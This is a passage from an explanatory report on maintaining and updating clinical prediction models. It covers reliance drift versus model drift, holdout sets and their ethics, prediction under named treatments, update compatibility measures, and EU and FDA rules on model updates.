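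The Bern team also found that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The team stopped sending doctors these alarms, but the model still made the predictions. Someone who later analysed the model's output without knowing this might conclude that doctors had started ignoring it.

To distinguish model drift from reliance drift, a hospital needs at least the following for each prediction:

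| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and alert threshold | A software update can look like a change in patients or staff |
| Prediction and time | Later tests and treatment may change the score |
| Whether a clinician saw it, and when | An unseen prediction can't influence a decision |
| The clinician's prior judgement, where available | Agreement is evidence of reliance only if she would have decided differently |
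| Action and time | It shows which patients received more than usual care |
| Reason for following or rejecting it | "Already treated" and "I don't believe it" are different overrides |
| Outcome and its source | A label copied from the prediction can't test the prediction |

Prior judgement is the hardest item to collect, since wards rarely record what clinicians thought before they saw the tool's output. A hospital could ask for it in a random sample of cases, but committing to an answer first may make clinicians less likely to defer to the tool. Linking actions and outcomes to a prediction is also difficult. Noori and colleagues note that the link is often indirect or delayed, and that it is harder to attribute a decision to one person in a hospital team than in an outpatient clinic. They suggest recording how strong each link is.

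Clinicians' reasons are easier to collect, but the collection method can bias them. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that lets radiologists rate a model's output and opens a fixed questionnaire after a negative rating. This should provide useful detail about disagreements but will reveal less about automation bias, since radiologists won't report errors they have accepted.

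### Telling two patterns apart

In the earlier hospital example, a model flags 300 patients, half of whom would have a harmful event under usual care, and treatment halves that risk. In the first quarter, clinicians treat 80% of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to their true risk. The table shows two possible second quarters with the same model version and alert threshold.

| | First quarter | Second quarter: reliance falls | Second quarter: patients' risk rises |
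|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients treated | 240 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Events among untreated | 30 of 60 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Events among treated | 60 of 240 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 80 of 240 (33%) |
| Recorded PPV | 30% | 40% | 40% |

A hospital that looked only at PPV would think that the model had improved in both cases, although 30 more patients had an event.

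When reliance falls, the event rates among treated and untreated patients stay the same, so the model's predictions are as good as before and retraining it would be a mistake. The hospital should instead check whether clinicians saw the predictions and why they rejected them. If the share of alerts they open has fallen from 95% to 50%, the cause may be workload or a change in how the alerts appear. If they still open the alerts but more often say they reject the predictions because they don't believe them, they have probably lost trust. Davis and colleagues similarly recommend combining users' feedback with measures of how staff use a tool.

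When patients' risk rises, clinicians treat as many flagged patients as before, but events become more common among both the treated and the untreated. A predicted risk of 50% is then too low. The hospital should check for sicker patients, a new laboratory method or a change in how staff record the outcome, and may need to recalibrate the model.

Real records will be less clear. The rise from 30 to 40 events among 60 untreated patients could be due to chance, so the hospital would want another quarter's data or similar evidence from the treated group. Clinicians might also have changed which patients they treat. If they began leaving sicker patients untreated, events would rise in the untreated group but fall in the treated group. A sample of prior judgements would help, because the hospital could compare treated and untreated patients whom clinicians had considered equally ill before seeing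 the prediction.

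## How can a model be updated safely?

If a hospital keeps using an old model, the predictions gradually become less accurate for its patients. If it retrains the model on recent records, the new version may learn from data that the old one influenced. The new version may also make mistakes in cases where clinicians have learned to expect correct predictions. Researchers have proposed a method for each problem, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and past records.

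Updates are seldom urgent. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted death stayed useful for more than a year and then slowly declined. The paper also warns that training a model on new patients can make it lose earlier knowledge, so it may do worse on a rare disease it used to recognise.

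### Patients who receive no prediction

A holdout set, in the sense used here, is a group of patients for whom the hospital deliberately calculates no prediction. (In machine learning, the term more often means test data that developers set aside.) Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe the method in detail:

1. Shortly before an update, the hospital randomly chooses some patients for the holdout set.
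2. Clinicians treat these patients as they would without the model, and can offer them any treatment.
3. All other patients get predictions as usual.
4. Developers train the new version on the holdout patients only.
5. The hospital uses the new version until the next update, when it chooses a new holdout set.

In the earlier example of a harmful drug, the retrained model predicted a risk of 14% because doctors had taken most patients off the drug. If the hospital had withheld predictions for 1,000 of the patients and their doctors had kept them on the drug, about 300 would have needed admission, and the new model would have predicted the correct 30%. But withholding the predictions would have led to about 160 admissions that they could have prevented.

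The hospital has to create the holdout set on purpose. Patients who got a prediction but no extra treatment can't replace it, because they are a selected group. With a holdout set, developers also don't have to guess which records the old model affected, as they do when they discard suspect records.

Clinicians' reliance on the model can still bias the data from held-out patients. If doctors learn from the model which patients are at high risk, they may treat similar held-out patients sooner. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept a lasting change of this kind as part of usual care, and suggest that some clinicians could see only held-out patients. But a doctor who has come to depend on alerts might wait for one that never comes. Held-out patients would then get worse care than before the model existed, and the new model would overestimate the risk under ordinary care.

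### How large should the holdout set be?

If the holdout set is too small, the new model will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as:

total cost = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

*N* is the number of patients, and *n* is the number held out. The hospital chooses a quantity to reduce, such as the number of harmful events. *k*₁ is the average of that quantity per patient without a prediction, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average per patient whose prediction comes from a model trained on *n* people.

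Suppose there are 100,000 patients, and 10% would have an event if no predictions were made. The rate would be 8% with a perfect model and 8% plus 10/*n* with a model trained on *n* patients.

| Patients held out | Event rate with a prediction | Total events |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 9,010 |
| 7,000 | 8.1% | 8,273 |
| 20,000 | 8.05% | 8,440 |
| 50,000 | 8.02% | 9,010 |

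The best size for the holdout set is about 7,000 patients. Holding out 13,000 too many leads to 167 extra events, while holding out 6,000 too few leads to 737, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. With four times as many patients overall, the best size would only double, so the share held out would fall from 7% to 3.5%.

If clinicians acted on only half of the predictions and so got half of the benefit, each held-out patient would lose half as much, but the best size for the held-out group in this example would not change. The hospital can therefore choose a reasonable size without knowing exactly how often clinicians follow the model.

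Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the women. A second estimation method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases.

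By the paper's figures, about 240 of the 10,271 women without a score would develop pre-eclampsia, compared with about 210 if they had received one. (The paper gives the rate without a score as both 2.35% and 2.2%, and the lower figure would roughly halve the difference.) The calculation assumed that doctors would give aspirin to exactly the 10% of women with the highest scores. It used synthetic data, so no pregnant woman actually went without a score.

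### Is it ethical to withhold a prediction?

An obvious objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use all the information that could help her patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this objection seriously in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Held-out patients bear a risk for the benefit of others, usually without agreeing to it. A patient who knew that the hospital could calculate her risk might reasonably expect her doctor to see the result.

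Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives also harm patients, but less visibly. If the hospital never updates the model, or if it retrains the model on influenced records, everyone gets worse predictions. They prove that the total harm under either policy grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. With a well-chosen holdout set and frequent enough updates, it grows only as *N*^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm. The proof assumes that the true risks keep drifting and that more accurate predictions always lead to better outcomes. The second assumption is doubtful for a tool that clinicians often ignore.

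Asking for consent would partly answer the objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might be less accurate for people who rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues compare this with two kinds of random selection. Choosing individual patients gives the most representative data. Choosing whole hospitals or districts gives everyone in the same place the same care, but the chosen places may be unusual, and care would depend on where a patient lives. They also warn that holding patients out without consent could damage trust in the health service.

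Chislett and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about holdout sets in their two case studies. SPARRA is a Scottish model that predicts emergency admission within a year, and family doctors can see its scores. A holdout set might be acceptable there because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is one of many things a doctor considers. For the Epic sepsis model, they consider a holdout set a gross violation of research ethics, because sepsis can kill within hours and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent.

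The verdict on sepsis depends on the assumption that the alerts help. Where staff ignore most of them, withholding alerts would change little, and nobody could be sure that it made care worse. Chislett and colleagues argue that a model in use is either known to be beneficial, so withholding it is a sacrifice, or no better than ordinary care, so the hospital should drop it. But many hospitals have never found out whether their model helps. They could use a randomly chosen holdout set to find out, as well as to provide training data, and the ethical case for doing so is much stronger than Chislett and colleagues allow.

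### Predicting risk under a named treatment

A holdout set shows the risk under usual care, which already includes treatment. In the earlier example of severe infections, early treatment made the sickest patients look slightly safer than milder cases. A holdout set would reproduce that pattern, because doctors would treat the sickest patients even without a prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their pre-eclampsia example, where some women in the original data may have taken aspirin.

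A model can instead predict the outcome under a stated treatment policy, such as "continue the drug" or "start antibiotics within an hour". Developers then use everyone's records, including those of patients whose care the old model influenced. They need to know which treatment each patient received, when it began, and what the doctor knew at the time. In a 2026 review of models that follow patients over time, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the main requirements are:

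- **Exchangeability.** As in monitoring, patients who got a treatment must otherwise have had the same prospects as those who didn't, here after allowing for their whole recorded history.
- **Positivity.** For every kind of history, some patients must have received each treatment that the model is supposed to consider.
- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of a patient who received a treatment must be the outcome that the policy would have produced, so "continue the drug" can't mean one dose in the records and another in the policy.

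Doctors often act on things they don't write down, such as how frail a patient looks or what the family wants. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients on the harmful drug, 500 look frail and have a 50% risk of admission if they keep taking it. The other 500 look robust and have a 10% risk. Stopping the drug cuts the risk by two-thirds in both groups. Doctors stop it for all of the frail patients and for 300 of the robust ones.

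| | Continued the drug | Stopped the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked frail** | no patients | 83 of 500 admitted |
| **Looked robust** | 20 of 200 admitted | 10 of 300 admitted |
| **All patients** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 93 of 800 (12%) |

If the records omit frailty, the drug appears slightly protective. A model of the policy "continue the drug" would predict a 10% risk, although the true average is 30%. Recording frailty would show that stopping helps robust patients, but the model still couldn't estimate the risk for frail patients who continue, because the records include no such patients. The more closely doctors follow a rule or a trusted model, the more of these gaps the records will have.

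Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British health services record treatments well enough for this approach. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a decision. That matters for estimating what doctors would have done without the model. It matters less for a model of a named treatment, which requires data on what the patient received and why, but not on whether the score prompted it.

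*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* discusses the more radical option of fixing in advance which treatment follows from which score. Developers would then know how the model affects care. But clinicians would no longer be free to reject a bad prediction, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom a score that prescribes treatment counts as a medical device.

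### New errors in familiar cases

An update can lead to worse decisions even if its training data are perfect. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) show in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make its users less accurate, because it fails in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. They define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

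Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930, with 850 in common:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| **Old model wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 850/900, or 94.4%, which is close to the lowest value possible. Two models with these accuracies must share at least 830 correct answers, for a minimum of 92.2%. The update corrects 80 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones.

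Whether the 50 new mistakes matter depends on what the clinician has learned. In this example, she has learned to recognise some of the cases the old model gets wrong. She decides those correctly herself and accepts the model's answer in all the others. After the update, she continues to do both.

| Old model's errors she recognises | Correct decisions, old model | Correct decisions, new model |
|---|---|---|
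| None | 900 | 930 |
| Half | 950 | 940 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 |

The update makes her decisions worse if she had learned to recognise more than 37.5% of the old model's errors. A clinician who accepts every answer benefits from any gain in accuracy. Incompatible updates therefore do the most harm to clinicians who had best learned when to rely on the old model. The experiments on track records suggest that many clinicians recognise few of a tool's errors, so the problem may be smaller in medicine than the principle suggests. It should still be real for radiologists who know which shadows their software misreads.

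Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalizing the new model during training for mistakes the old one did not make. A larger penalty makes the new model more compatible but usually less accurate. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that this method can limit how well an update handles changes in patients, and that measuring compatibility requires correct answers, which may not be available.

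Copied labels make this worse. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and clinicians had accepted all 100 of the old model's errors in the example. The old model would appear right every time in the records, and compatibility would appear to be 87%. The 80 corrections would count as new mistakes, and the penalty would train the new model to repeat the old model's errors. Developers need labels that the old model did not influence, from a holdout set or from experts who haven't seen its answers.

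### Compatibility for rankings

Bansal and colleagues' measure requires a threshold that turns each prediction into a yes or a no. Many clinical models instead rank patients by risk, and doctors decide how far down the list to go based on available beds or staff. Ötles, Denton and Wiens propose a measure for these models in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023).

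The AUC and rank-based compatibility both use every pair of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. The AUC is the share of these pairs that a model ranks correctly. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new model also ranks correctly. In a small example with 30 pairs, the old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28. Both models rank the same 25 pairs correctly, so the compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

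As with the simpler measure, the possible range of compatibility depends on how good the two models are. If the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.83 after an update, compatibility must be between 79% and 100%. Nobody yet knows what value is good enough for clinicians.

Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on 8,577 intensive care patients from the Boston hospital whose records Adam and colleagues used. They trained an original model on data from 1,000 patients to predict death in hospital, trained updated versions on data from another 5,000, and compared the models on the remaining 2,577. Some updates used ordinary training and others also penalised incompatible rankings. They repeated the procedure 40 times, dividing the patients at random each time.

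| | Ordinary update | Update with penalty | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based compatibility | 0.947 | 0.966 | +0.019 (0.005 to 0.035) |
| AUC | 0.837 | 0.828 | −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011) |

(The AUC of the ordinary update is a calculation from the other two figures.)

With the penalty, the new model reversed 34 of every 1,000 pairs that the old one had ranked correctly, instead of 53. Ötles and colleagues conclude that developers can improve compatibility without losing discrimination. This is a little too favourable, because the interval for the AUC includes a loss of 0.03, which 19 fewer reversed pairs in 1,000 would not justify. The figures also come from only one of 121 combinations of settings. Compatibility improved significantly without a significant loss of AUC in 57 of these, so the result isn't limited to one combination, but on average there was a trade-off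 between the two.

No clinicians took part in the study, and Ötles and colleagues say they have not established how the measure relates to what users expect of a model. A doctor on a ward sees a few patients at a time and may never notice that two of them have changed places in the model's ranking. She is more likely to notice when a sepsis alert stops firing for patients it used to flag. Ötles and colleagues recommend the threshold-based measure for such alerts.

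Telling clinicians that the model has changed would be an easier protection. Davis and colleagues suggest that well-run maintenance can be nearly invisible to users and so preserve their trust. That is reasonable when a repair restores the model's old behaviour, but clinicians who know the old model's errors need a warning if the updated model makes errors in different cases. There is little evidence on how well warnings work. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept their trust in a system even after an update had made it worse, and another in which a simple notice of an update helped to repair trust after failures. Neither result shows that a notice helps clinicians find the new errors, and a notice that only restores trust could make them less careful.

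### Comparing the methods

The methods protect against different problems, so a hospital could need more than one.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout set | Training data, from the old model's influence | Some patients get no prediction | Simulations |
| Prediction under a named treatment | The meaning of a predicted risk when treatment varies | Detailed records of treatments and the reasons for them | Depends on assumptions that records alone can't confirm |
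| Compatible update | Clinicians' knowledge of when to trust the model | Often some accuracy | Past records; no test with clinicians in Ötles and colleagues' study |

Chislett and colleagues say that holdout sets are not yet standard, but health services have withheld predictions for other reasons. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that gave general practices a model for predicting emergency admissions. The practices received it in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The trial aimed to measure the model's effects, not to retrain it, but it shows that health services can withhold scores for a time where the danger isn't immediate.

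For a model like SPARRA, a small random holdout set seems the best choice, with a compatibility check before the new version goes live. For sepsis alerts, hospitals may have to rely on records of treatment and accept more uncertainty, unless they doubt that the alerts help. Keeping the old model for another year is also sensible if its errors are small and clinicians know them well.

### What the rules require

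The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions automation bias and feedback loops. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice from a language model misled even trained physicians.

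Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after they enter use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also address any feedback loops with suitable measures. Read literally, this may not cover a fixed model that a company replaces every year with a version trained on newer records, even though the new version could still learn from its predecessor's influence on those records.

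These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

In the United States, a developer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency's non-binding guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A developer could also use the plan to commit to a holdout set or a minimum level of compatibility.

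*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* called an earlier FDA proposal for updates of this kind potentially seriously flawed, because developers might retrain on influenced data. The present approach can avoid that flaw only if the test data are sound. In the drug example, the retrained model would have passed a calibration test on the latest records, even though its predictions led doctors to leave most patients on the drug.
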